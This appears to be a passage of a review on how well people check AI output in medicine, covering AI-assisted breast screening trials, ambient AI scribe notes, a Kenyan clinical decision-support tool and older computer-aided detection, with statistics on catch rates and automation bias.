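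Comparing centres can be misleading because they may differ in other ways, such as staff experience or the mix of women screened. Of the 43 centres, 14 nearly always hid the first decision from the second reader, 23 almost never did and six used both methods. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, but they also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decisions (5.09 percent instead of 5.35). Since that difference is 0.26 percentage points, more than half of the 0.45-point gap among second readers could reflect other differences between centres. First readers may also have behaved differently because they knew whether a colleague would see their decision.

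The six mixed centres allow a fairer comparison. Hidden decisions were associated with fewer recalls there too (odds ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.83 to 0.93). But the readers chose when to hide a decision, and they may not have chosen at random.

In an earlier Dutch comparison cited by Cooper's team, centres that recalled every woman flagged by either reader had a sensitivity of 83 percent when the first reader's decision was hidden from the second and 76 percent when it was visible. There were also fewer interval cancers when it was hidden. Those centres recalled every woman the first reader flagged, so hiding the decision could have helped only by leading second readers to flag more of the women the first reader had passed. The English records show no such effect. The Dutch result is hard to interpret because the rate of cancers found at screening did not differ between the two methods.

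### Why this check may work better than medication checks

In the English breast screening records, second readers caught a similar share of missed cancers whether or not they could see the first decision. There is therefore little evidence that independence, in the sense of hiding the first decision, explains why breast screening had better results than medicine checks by nurses in Sydney, who almost never checked independently.

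The rule may matter mainly because it makes the second reader search the images herself and enter her own decision, even when she can see her colleague's. A nurse who has heard her colleague's figure, by contrast, can agree without working out the dose. The quick second look in Massachusetts produced a smaller gain, which fits this explanation, but that hospital differed from the English centres in many other ways. All the English second readers had to do a full reading, so their records contain no lighter check for comparison.

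Arbitration also gives a lone objector a way to raise a concern. In the simulated trial by Douglass and colleagues, nurses sometimes talked a worried partner out of a correct objection. In an English screening centre, the objection is already on the computer, and a third reader or a group must consider it. The records show that this step cuts recalls, but not whether it also makes second readers more willing to disagree.

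English readers also have scheduled screening sessions, read thousands of cases a year and have their results reviewed annually. Any of these might keep them careful, but the requirements apply throughout the programme, so the records can't be used to separate their effects. The European panel found that double reading helps less experienced readers more, which suggests that practice alone does not explain what the second reader adds. Practice may improve the first reader as much as the second, leaving fewer cancers for the second to find.

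Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measure errors. Screening programmes follow hundreds of thousands of women, so researchers eventually learn about many of the cancers that readers missed. The intensive care unit that dropped its double checks had data only on reported errors.

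## Trials and deployments of AI inside compulsory double reading

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, followed radiologists in a screening programme as they considered AI results alongside a colleague's reading in their ordinary work. The human readings were compulsory and only the AI viewer was optional, so the study can't compare required with voluntary human review of AI output. It does count some of the AI errors that people caught under a required check.

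### Cancers found with and without the AI viewer

Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women. Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers submitted the report from the AI viewer. Of the 260,739 women in this group, 152,970 had only one reader who used the viewer. The other 201,079 women in the study, whose readers both reported without it, formed the control group.

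Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6 percent (95% interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The adjustment to these rates matters a great deal. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and radiologists recalled more women in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4). The adjustment balanced the share of tagged examinations and the mix of radiologists between the groups. As a test, Eisemann and colleagues ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention and found a difference of only 0.8 percent. That makes the adjusted result more credible, though a randomised trial would be better evidence. At least one author was affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

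More than half of the gain in cancer detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, like some of the extra cancers that a second human reader finds.

### How often people caught a wrong "normal"

If the software tags an examination "normal" and the woman has cancer, the tag is an AI error. Readers who recall her and find the cancer have caught it. The study's counts for tagged examinations give these rates:

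| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Women who had a biopsy | 82 (5.3 per 10,000) | 86 (8.0 per 10,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Readers using the AI viewer found these cancers at a little over half the rate of readers without it. The gap is consistent with automation bias, but it doesn't prove that the tag made any reader complacent. It resembles the result of the experiment in which NHS readers, when they could see the AI's output, missed more of the cancers it had missed.

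The difference between the two rates is based on only 45 cancers. The ratio of the rates is 0.55, and the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/20 + 1/25), or 0.30, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.31 to just under 1.00. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20.

Selection is a bigger problem, because radiologists could see the tag before they chose a viewer. Some told the researchers they read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which has a tab for going through them quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons to switch. For part of the study the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and marks made in it did not display properly at consensus meetings if a colleague had used other software. A radiologist who spotted something odd in a tagged examination might have switched for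 the same reasons. If her colleague also reported without the AI viewer, any cancer they found would count in the right-hand column, even though she had seen the tag.

The AI also influenced the control group, because anyone who looked at the worklist and then changed software already knew the AI's conclusion.

The upper rows of the table are evidence against simple complacency. Readers who trusted the tag too much should have questioned it less often, yet the AI group had slightly more consensus meetings and recalls per tagged examination. Those recalls led to fewer biopsies and fewer detected cancers. The tagged examinations in the AI group may have contained fewer cancers to begin with, or readers may have questioned the tag in the wrong cases. In many of these examinations, the doubt may also have come from a second reader who was not using the AI viewer.

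None of these figures is a catch rate, because nobody knows how many cancers the AI tagged "normal" and both readers then passed. If the AI group had 20 such cancers, all visible on the images, the readers would have caught half of the AI's errors. If it had five, they would have caught 80 percent. Only follow-up for interval cancers could provide the actual number.

Reading times are just as hard to interpret. In the AI viewer, the median was 16 seconds for examinations the AI had tagged and 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified. Radiologists may have hurried because of the tag, or the images may have been easier to read. Without baseline times, it is impossible to tell which.

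The rule required two readers for each of the 262,055 examinations tagged "normal", so they made about 11,600 readings for every wrongly tagged cancer they found. English second readers found an extra cancer in about every 1,280 readings. The German readers recalled 68 women with a "normal" tag for each one who had cancer, compared with about seven recalls per cancer across the whole programme.

### What readers did with the AI's warnings

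The viewer's safety net warns readers when they call an examination normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations crossed the threshold for a warning. Readers had called 2,233 of these normal, so they saw the warning, and they accepted it in 1,077 cases (48 percent). Consensus meetings then recalled 541 of those women, of whom 204 had cancer, including 142 with invasive cancer. More than a third of the women recalled after an accepted warning had cancer, compared with about 15 percent of all women recalled in the study.

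Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the effect when they write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Each warning went to a reader who had judged the images normal, but a second reader also examined them and may have flagged some of the same tumours independently. The warnings still contributed to about 12 percent of the cancers found in the AI group.

Readers spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a warning, six times as long as on those tagged "normal". The warning made them return to a case that had raised no suspicion, the kind of case where a purely voluntary check fails. They did not have to agree with the AI, and in more than half of the cases they disagreed.

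The outcomes for the women behind the 1,156 rejected warnings matter as much as the 204 cancers. Readers who were right to reject a warning spared the woman needless tests, but those who were wrong missed the same cancer twice, the second time with its location outlined on the screen. Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of follow-up to find out which rejections were wrong. Even if cancer were only a tenth as common after a rejected warning as after an accepted one, readers would have dismissed about 22 cancers.

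### When only the AI is suspicious

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Any examination above a set AI score had to be discussed at a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

Because the AI and both radiologists read the same women's mammograms, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. One radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. AI as the only reader found about as many as two radiologists (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04). Even then, people at a consensus meeting decided whom to recall, so the number of cancers found depends partly on how often they accept the AI's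 findings.

De Vries and colleagues used AI in live practice at their Scottish centre, where it flagged for recall 1,345 of 10,889 women whom routine double reading had cleared. Two or three people then reviewed each of these cases, knowing what the AI had marked. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. These were in addition to the 106 cancers that routine reading had found.

| Time spent on the extra review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
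|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Reviewers rejected most flags within half a minute. In 54 percent of the rejected cases, they noted that the marked area had not changed much since an earlier mammogram, and in another 30 percent the area looked benign. Reviewers recalled women more often after longer reviews, but this doesn't show that longer reviews catch more cancers, because people spend longer on cases that worry them.

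The reviews took little time and found about one cancer in every 122 cases, roughly ten times the rate at which English second readers find extra cancers. In four of the 11 cancers, someone had already raised a suspicion and ordinary arbitration had dismissed it, but the AI's flag led to another look. As with the German warnings, nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women the reviewers cleared had cancer.

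In the Scottish study, the AI did not check every examination. A coding error in older software kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and it could not read another 1,260 examinations. All these women still had two human readers, because the AI was an addition to the required check. A programme that used the AI in place of a reader would have needed a way to detect the missed examinations and bring in a second person.

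### Cancers that arbiters overruled

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used Google's mammography system to study what happens to the cancers in such rejected cases. They took old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and followed the women's records for 39 months. They compared the original two human readers with the first reader paired with the AI. Working in twos, 22 present-day readers then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that the centres' rules would have sent for arbitration. Their decisions did not affect any patient.

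The long follow-up brought in cancers that nobody had found at the original screen, which is why the overall percentages look low:

| Share of cancers marked for recall | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
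| Found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the pair with AI flagged about twice as many future interval cancers as the human pair, and the ratio was even higher for cancers found at the next screen. Arbitration removed most of this advantage. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly marked for recall. Of these, 13 had cancers found at the original screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screen.

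Some of those decisions were reasonable on the evidence the arbiters had. Expert readers had marked the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbiter who saw healthy tissue there was right about that spot. In 24 cases, however, the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20 it had marked the cancer and other areas, and in four it had found one of several cancers.

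Earlier mammograms also contributed to decisions against the AI. Three quarters of the 93 women had some on file, and arbiters said these had changed their decision in about two thirds of those cases. The AI used only the four current images. Comparing a spot with an earlier image is good practice because an unchanged spot is usually harmless, but the comparison can't rule out cancer.

Overruling the AI also prevented many needless recalls. By the study's percentages, arbiters cleared about 3,900 healthy women whom the first reader or the AI had flagged for recall, but they also dismissed about 117 women with cancer, or one for about every 33 needless recalls avoided. These arbiters' main problem was the opposite of automation bias, since they rejected many of the AI's correct flags along with most of its false alarms.

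Arbitrations rose by 53 percent overall, and by 142 percent at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues still estimated a 40 percent saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

### When the AI's threshold shifts

The number of cases people must review depends on the AI's threshold for flagging one. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's system on the records of 115,973 women at five NHS services. The system flagged 54.1 percent of the cancers that emerged within 39 months, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. It would also have recalled more women, 6.5 percent compared with 5.5 percent.

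The researchers then connected the system to two London services for about two months, without showing its results to the readers. With thresholds based on older images, it flagged 11.3 percent of the women for recall at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks the researchers made the AI less sensitive, which lowered its rates to 6.7 and 10 percent. At the second service, its rate was still more than five points above the human rate, although the team had aimed for a gap of no more than two.

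Kelly and colleagues attribute the extra flags to several changes since 2016, when most of the older images were taken, including newer X-ray machines. In the earlier records, the AI had recalled 10.9 percent of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3 percent of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. In a working programme, arbiters would have had to review the sudden extra flags, with less time for each case and more reason to expect a false alarm. According to the theory of checking, both lower the catch rate.

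An AI that starts flagging too many images is easy to notice because its recall rate climbs within days. One that starts missing cancers would be harder to detect. Weekly rates in the London services varied so much that the researchers found drift difficult to spot, and interval cancers take years to appear. In the meantime, human readers who examine every image can catch some of the cancers the AI misses.

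### One reader for low-risk women

The Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,915 women and is the best evidence on how AI changes screening results. It relaxed the two-reader rule for low-risk women but did not compare required with voluntary review, because a human still had to read every woman's examination and no radiologist chose which cases got a second reading. The control group had ordinary double reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that in the AI group, only examinations with the top AI score of 10 had two readers, and those scored 1 to 9 had one. Radiologists in that group also had the AI's output to support their decisions.

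Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and made 44 percent fewer readings. An early analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, 6.1 compared with 5.1, which Sánchez notes was not statistically significant. False positives did not rise significantly in the full trial.

The final results, published in 2026, also covered interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a reduction of 12 percent. If the two groups were about the same size, that is a difference of about 11 women. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that the reduction was not statistically significant and that the researchers had designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning whether AI-supported reading was no more than a set margin worse.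 The trial therefore supports the claim that relaxing the rule did no appreciable harm, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity (the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears) was 98.5 percent in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so in the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78 percent. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would have caused symptoms before the next screen. The position paper reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes,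 and describes this as a sign of real benefit.

MASAI gave radiologists AI support and also removed many second readings. No group had both AI and two readers for every mammogram, so the trial can't show what the missing second readers would have found. A study from South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, offers a rough guide to the effect of AI support alone. Cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with AI, and recalls did not change significantly.

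When researchers ran the version of the software used in MASAI on past Norwegian examinations, it gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, the rest, about one in eight, would have had only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent, which lowers the figure to about one in 15. These cancers are the most exposed to automation bias, because the only radiologist to see the images would also see that the AI had scored them as less suspicious.

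Denmark's Capital Region already uses AI in routine screening. De Vries and colleagues cite results showing that screening there found one more cancer per 1,000 women, with 20.5 percent fewer recalls and a third less reading. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may account for part of the improvement.

### Clearing women without a human reading

A programme could go further and let the AI clear low-risk women by itself. No human would then read those cases, so every error among them would go uncaught.

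Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal" and all of those women had got a clear result. Reading work would have fallen by 57 percent. The detection rate in the AI group would still have been 16.7 percent above the control group's, and the recall rate would have been 15 percent below it. Of the 2,881 cancers across both groups, human readers found only 45, or 1.6 percent, in tagged examinations. Reading those examinations also led to about 3,000 false alarms.

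A retrospective study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in Norway produced a similar estimate. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a workflow in which the AI reads first and radiologists see only the examinations it rates as high-risk. This workflow could cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found.

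On these figures, a required human check of the AI's most confident "normal" results catches few errors for the effort. But both estimates count only cancers that the original readers found, and assume that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did before. Radiologists might do better, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and without the tagged examinations, cancer in the German programme would have been more than twice as common among the images people read (about 14 per 1,000 instead of 6). They could also do worse if they had to concentrate on difficult images all day.

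The calculations also assume that the AI keeps performing as it did in the study. Under the German rule, two people would still read each image if a fault made the AI tag cancers "normal". If nobody read the images it tagged normal, the first sign of the fault might be a rise in interval cancers.

### England's randomised trial

A much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is now testing AI in the NHS programme. The University of Cambridge announced on 23 November 2026 that the trial had begun in Cambridgeshire (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua). The researchers plan to include nearly 700,000 women at about 30 sites. The £10 million trial will run over the next three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

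The trial will allocate whole clinic days at random to one of three arms, as set out in the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025):

- In the control arm, two people read the images without AI.
- In one AI arm, a person reads first and the AI then replaces the second reader, looking for cancers that the person may have missed.
- In the other, the AI rates the images first. One person reads those with a low rating and two read those with a high rating, and all of them can see the AI's rating.

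In every arm, people settle disagreements by arbitration. In the last arm, any case that gets a very high AI rating also goes to arbitration, whatever the readers think, so they can't dismiss it on their own.

Like MASAI, EDITH keeps at least one compulsory human reading and will not test voluntary review. It may still help show how people check AI. In one arm the human reader forms an opinion before the AI gives its answer, and in the other the reader already knows the AI's rating. The arms also differ in how many people read each image, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of seeing the AI's rating first. The researchers will record how readers' performance varies with their experience, the length of a reading session and the AI's threshold.

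The researchers will consider it worthwhile to find at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Two humans will read any woman's images that the AI can't, but she will still be analysed in her AI arm, so the results will reflect how often the AI can't read images as well as how accurate it is. Recruitment should end in November 2028. The final analysis needs more than three years of follow-up, so figures on interval cancers are unlikely before the end of 2031.

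## Deployed AI whose output clinicians check as they see fit

Readers in breast screening must enter a decision for every woman, so a missing check shows up in the records. Doctors who use AI to write visit notes or draft replies to patients must also approve the text, but their approval is weak evidence of how closely they read it.

### What a signature covers

An *ambient scribe* is software that records a consultation and drafts a note from it, which the doctor can edit before signing. In *One note in three*, an audit of three such products, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write that people offer the clinician's signature as the reassurance about these tools. The clinician must sign the note, but reading it first is voluntary in practice.

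Many tools combine a required step with a voluntary one:

| Tool | What the clinician must do | What the clinician decides |
|---|---|---|
| Draft visit notes | Sign the note | How closely to read it |
| Draft replies to patients | Press "send" | Whether to use the draft, and how closely to read it |
| AI adviser in Kenyan clinics, first version | Nothing | Whether to ask for advice |
| The same adviser, later version, yellow warning | Nothing | Whether to open the warning |
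| The same adviser, later version, red warning | Open and acknowledge the warning | Whether to change anything |
| Older US software that marked mammograms | Read the images unaided first, though nobody enforced this | In practice, when to look at the marks |

### What doctors change in notes and messages

At UC Davis Health in California, 31 doctors volunteered to try an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and produced 7,545 notes with it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how much they edited 960 of these notes. Doctors left 143 of them (14.9 percent) unchanged, and in the median note they changed 9 percent of the words. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

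The doctors also examined 356 of their own drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18 percent, invented statements in 11.5 percent and wrongly included or misattributed material in 9.3 percent. In 19 drafts (5.3 percent), they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the plan.

If serious errors were as common in the 143 unchanged notes as in the drafts the doctors examined, about eight of the unchanged notes contained one. The true number may be lower, because a doctor who notices a serious error will normally edit the note. It may also be higher, because the doctors judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and may have overlooked some errors.

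*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of records, from UC Irvine Health. It compared the drafts and final versions of 71,173 note sections, counting only everyday and clinical medical terms. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 175 edited moderately and 28 edited heavily. The other four showed no change in these terms in any section, but they might have corrected numbers or dates, which this method ignores.

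*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 62,811 sections, clinicians dropped 216,199 draft sentences, replaced 52,542 and added 165,939. A heavily rewritten sentence counts as one dropped and one added. When clinicians changed how certain a statement sounded, they more often made it sound less certain, for instance by replacing "likely" with "possibly".

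Many of the edits concern facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes. Of these edits, 40 percent involved tests, procedures and orders, 30 percent involved symptoms and 27 percent involved medicines, while changes to tone or expressed certainty were rare. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 milligrams. The researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample doesn't measure how often clinicians leave a draft unchanged.

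These three studies come from one health system, so they don't independently confirm one another. They make it unlikely that most clinicians there sign drafts unread. They can't provide a catch rate because they record only the errors clinicians noticed.

Doctors seem to treat drafted messages with similar caution. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they went out. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that in the San Diego study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. The extra reading time suggests that many of them looked at the drafts. In the simulation with planted errors, by contrast,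 doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Doctors in live use may be more careful than the doctors in the simulation, because they can ignore a draft and start again, and they are answering their own patients. But they may miss just as many errors without anyone finding out.

### Better measures of a real check

An unchanged draft may be correct. The UC Davis doctors reported no problems in 68 percent of the drafts they examined, yet doctors there left only 15 percent of notes unchanged, so even a doctor who read every word could have signed far more notes without editing them.

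An edit also doesn't prove that a clinician checked the text carefully, as the message simulation showed. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 UC Irvine clinicians said they edited for accuracy, but also to reduce legal risk and meet billing rules. A doctor can add a billing phrase at the bottom of a note without reading the medication list. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to split each revised note into separate changes, each with a reason, such as a factual error or an omission. Sorting edits this way helps show what clinicians corrected, but not what they overlooked.

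A short time on screen can show that a doctor didn't read the whole note, since nobody can read a full page in three seconds. A long time is weaker evidence that the doctor did read it, because they may have been talking to a patient with the note open. Later corrections to signed notes are stronger evidence that an error got through, but like reports of medication errors, they include only the errors someone noticed.

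The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to compare both the draft and the signed note with a recording of the visit. Fox and colleagues made only the first comparison, between the draft and the visit. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models proposed errors, and two further AI reviewers tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this process in 31.3 percent of the notes. The figure fell to 24.8 percent when the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, which access to a patient's record might have prevented. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination.

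No doctor signed these notes as part of a patient's care, so the audit measures the scribes' errors but not which ones doctors catch. It found errors in between 28 and 97 percent of the notes in a sample, depending on how strictly the reviewers had to judge. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites another study that found errors in 70 percent of drafts. To calculate the share of errors that doctors catch, auditors would have to apply the same standard to the draft and the signed note.

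Auditors should also look for errors without knowing what others suspect. When Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians 46 possible errors, the clinicians accepted 45, including all 13 that the AI reviewers had rejected. Nearly all may have been genuine errors, or people asked to confirm an error may tend to agree.

Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a scribe vendor that found invented statements in 31 percent of its AI notes and in 20 percent of the notes doctors wrote for the same visits. Auditors of signed notes therefore need a comparison group of notes written without AI. Otherwise they will attribute errors to the scribe and its reviewer that doctors would have made anyway.

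None of these studies reports how many of the errors in real drafts remained after a doctor signed them. A randomised study of two AI scribes, covering 48,349 visits with the tools, surveyed doctors about errors but did not audit the notes. According to Zhou and colleagues, the doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but they could report only the errors they had noticed.

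### An AI that checks clinicians

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, AI reviews clinicians' work rather than the reverse. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

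In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that reviews every visit in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem. For a moderate concern, it shows a yellow bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. For a serious concern, a red warning interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can then continue without changing anything.

Penda randomly gave the software to half the clinicians in each clinic. It also ran the software silently for the others, to count the warnings they would have received. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the software's last response on at least one part of the visit was still red. At first, this share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so making clinicians acknowledge the warnings had changed little. One reason was that the software was slow and often delivered its advice too late.

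From March, managers and respected colleagues coached staff, discussed real cases and told each clinician how often she left warnings unresolved compared with her peers. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the rest. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the visit records for errors:

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, first month (95% interval) | Reduction after staff came under pressure (95% interval) |
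|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The change between the two periods is less certain than it looks in the table. The test used earlier for the Sydney nurses gives z values of about 2.0 for history-taking, 1.8 for treatment and 1.3 for diagnosis, so only history-taking passes the 1.96 threshold, and only just. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and clinicians had time to get used to it. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of a better tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

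A later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested the tool without extra incentives or enforcement. It compared 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool with 4,654 whose clinicians did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the first group and 2.0 percent in the second. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is consistent with a modest benefit or none. Clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. The two studies measured different outcomes, so they can't show whether extra incentives or enforcement would have reduced treatment failures.

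The Penda results suggest that having clinicians acknowledge a warning achieves little unless somebody follows up on what they do next. The same is probably true of having doctors sign AI-written notes. But Penda's clinicians received warnings that identified the problem, while a doctor checking a note has to find it herself. Penda could also count unresolved warnings automatically, but hospitals have no automatic count of the errors doctors leave in AI-written notes.

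Penda encouraged clinicians to act on the AI's advice, but someone who checks AI output must be willing to reject it. In other settings, ranking doctors by how often they follow the AI's advice could strengthen automation bias.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

From 1998, American radiologists could use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Under its instructions, radiologists were to read the images unaided first, then look at the marks, and not to drop a suspicion because the software had left the spot unmarked. Nobody enforced these instructions, and ordinary records did not show whether radiologists followed them.

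*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a systematic review of early evaluations, most of which found that CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader, though it also raised recalls. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues expected CAD to become increasingly important but acknowledged a debate about how well it worked in practice.

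Two large studies of routine screening did not find that computer-aided detection (CAD) improved cancer detection. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 American centres, seven of which adopted CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no significant rise in cancers found. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered 323,973 women. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it. Among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with CAD.

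That last comparison would make sense if some radiologists had stopped searching properly on their own and relied on the marks, but no one can prove this without a record of what they looked at first. CAD also marked so many harmless spots that radiologists learned to dismiss most marks, including some on real cancers.

Current systems are much more accurate than CAD and usually score the whole examination as well as marking spots, so CAD's poor results don't predict theirs. But higher accuracy also gives radiologists more reason to trust the software when it is wrong. Software can now require radiologists to read the images before seeing its output, which CAD's instructions only recommended. The German safety net does this, but the "normal" tag in the same product shows the AI's assessment first.

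### Whether clinicians check the right cases

In the theory section's example, voluntary checking catches more errors than a required check only if the cases people choose to check contain more than about 54 percent of the errors. No study described here measures that share for AI output in live use. The pathologists who asked for second opinions were fairly good at sensing which cases contained errors, but they were judging their own diagnoses, not AI output.

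The closest evidence comes from the Kenyan trial, in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and clinicians' responses to them. The panel considered 92 percent of the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged only 284 of these decisions (28.4 percent) clinically justified. In at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice, because only 232 decisions involved not following it at all.

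These clinicians often judged badly even after a warning about where to look, which is some evidence against voluntary checking. But the panel assessed how they responded to advice they had already seen. Choosing which of 50 drafts to read carefully is a different skill, and clinicians could be better or worse at it.

The AI's own warnings can help reviewers choose which visits to check. In the earlier Penda study, doctors found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the last treatment warning was red, 54 percent where it was yellow and 34 percent where it was green. A reviewer who checked only the red visits would find errors more often than one who picked visits at random, but would miss every error in the yellow and green visits.

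The UC Davis figures weakly suggest that the amount of editing doesn't closely follow the number of errors. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34 percent of the words in their notes, yet reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they assessed. Family doctors changed 8 percent, and some of their drafts had serious problems. The groups were small, the two sets of figures covered different numbers of notes, and the specialists may have preferred another style. Still, a hospital that took heavy editing as a sign of well-chosen checks might have ranked these departments by their writing habits instead.

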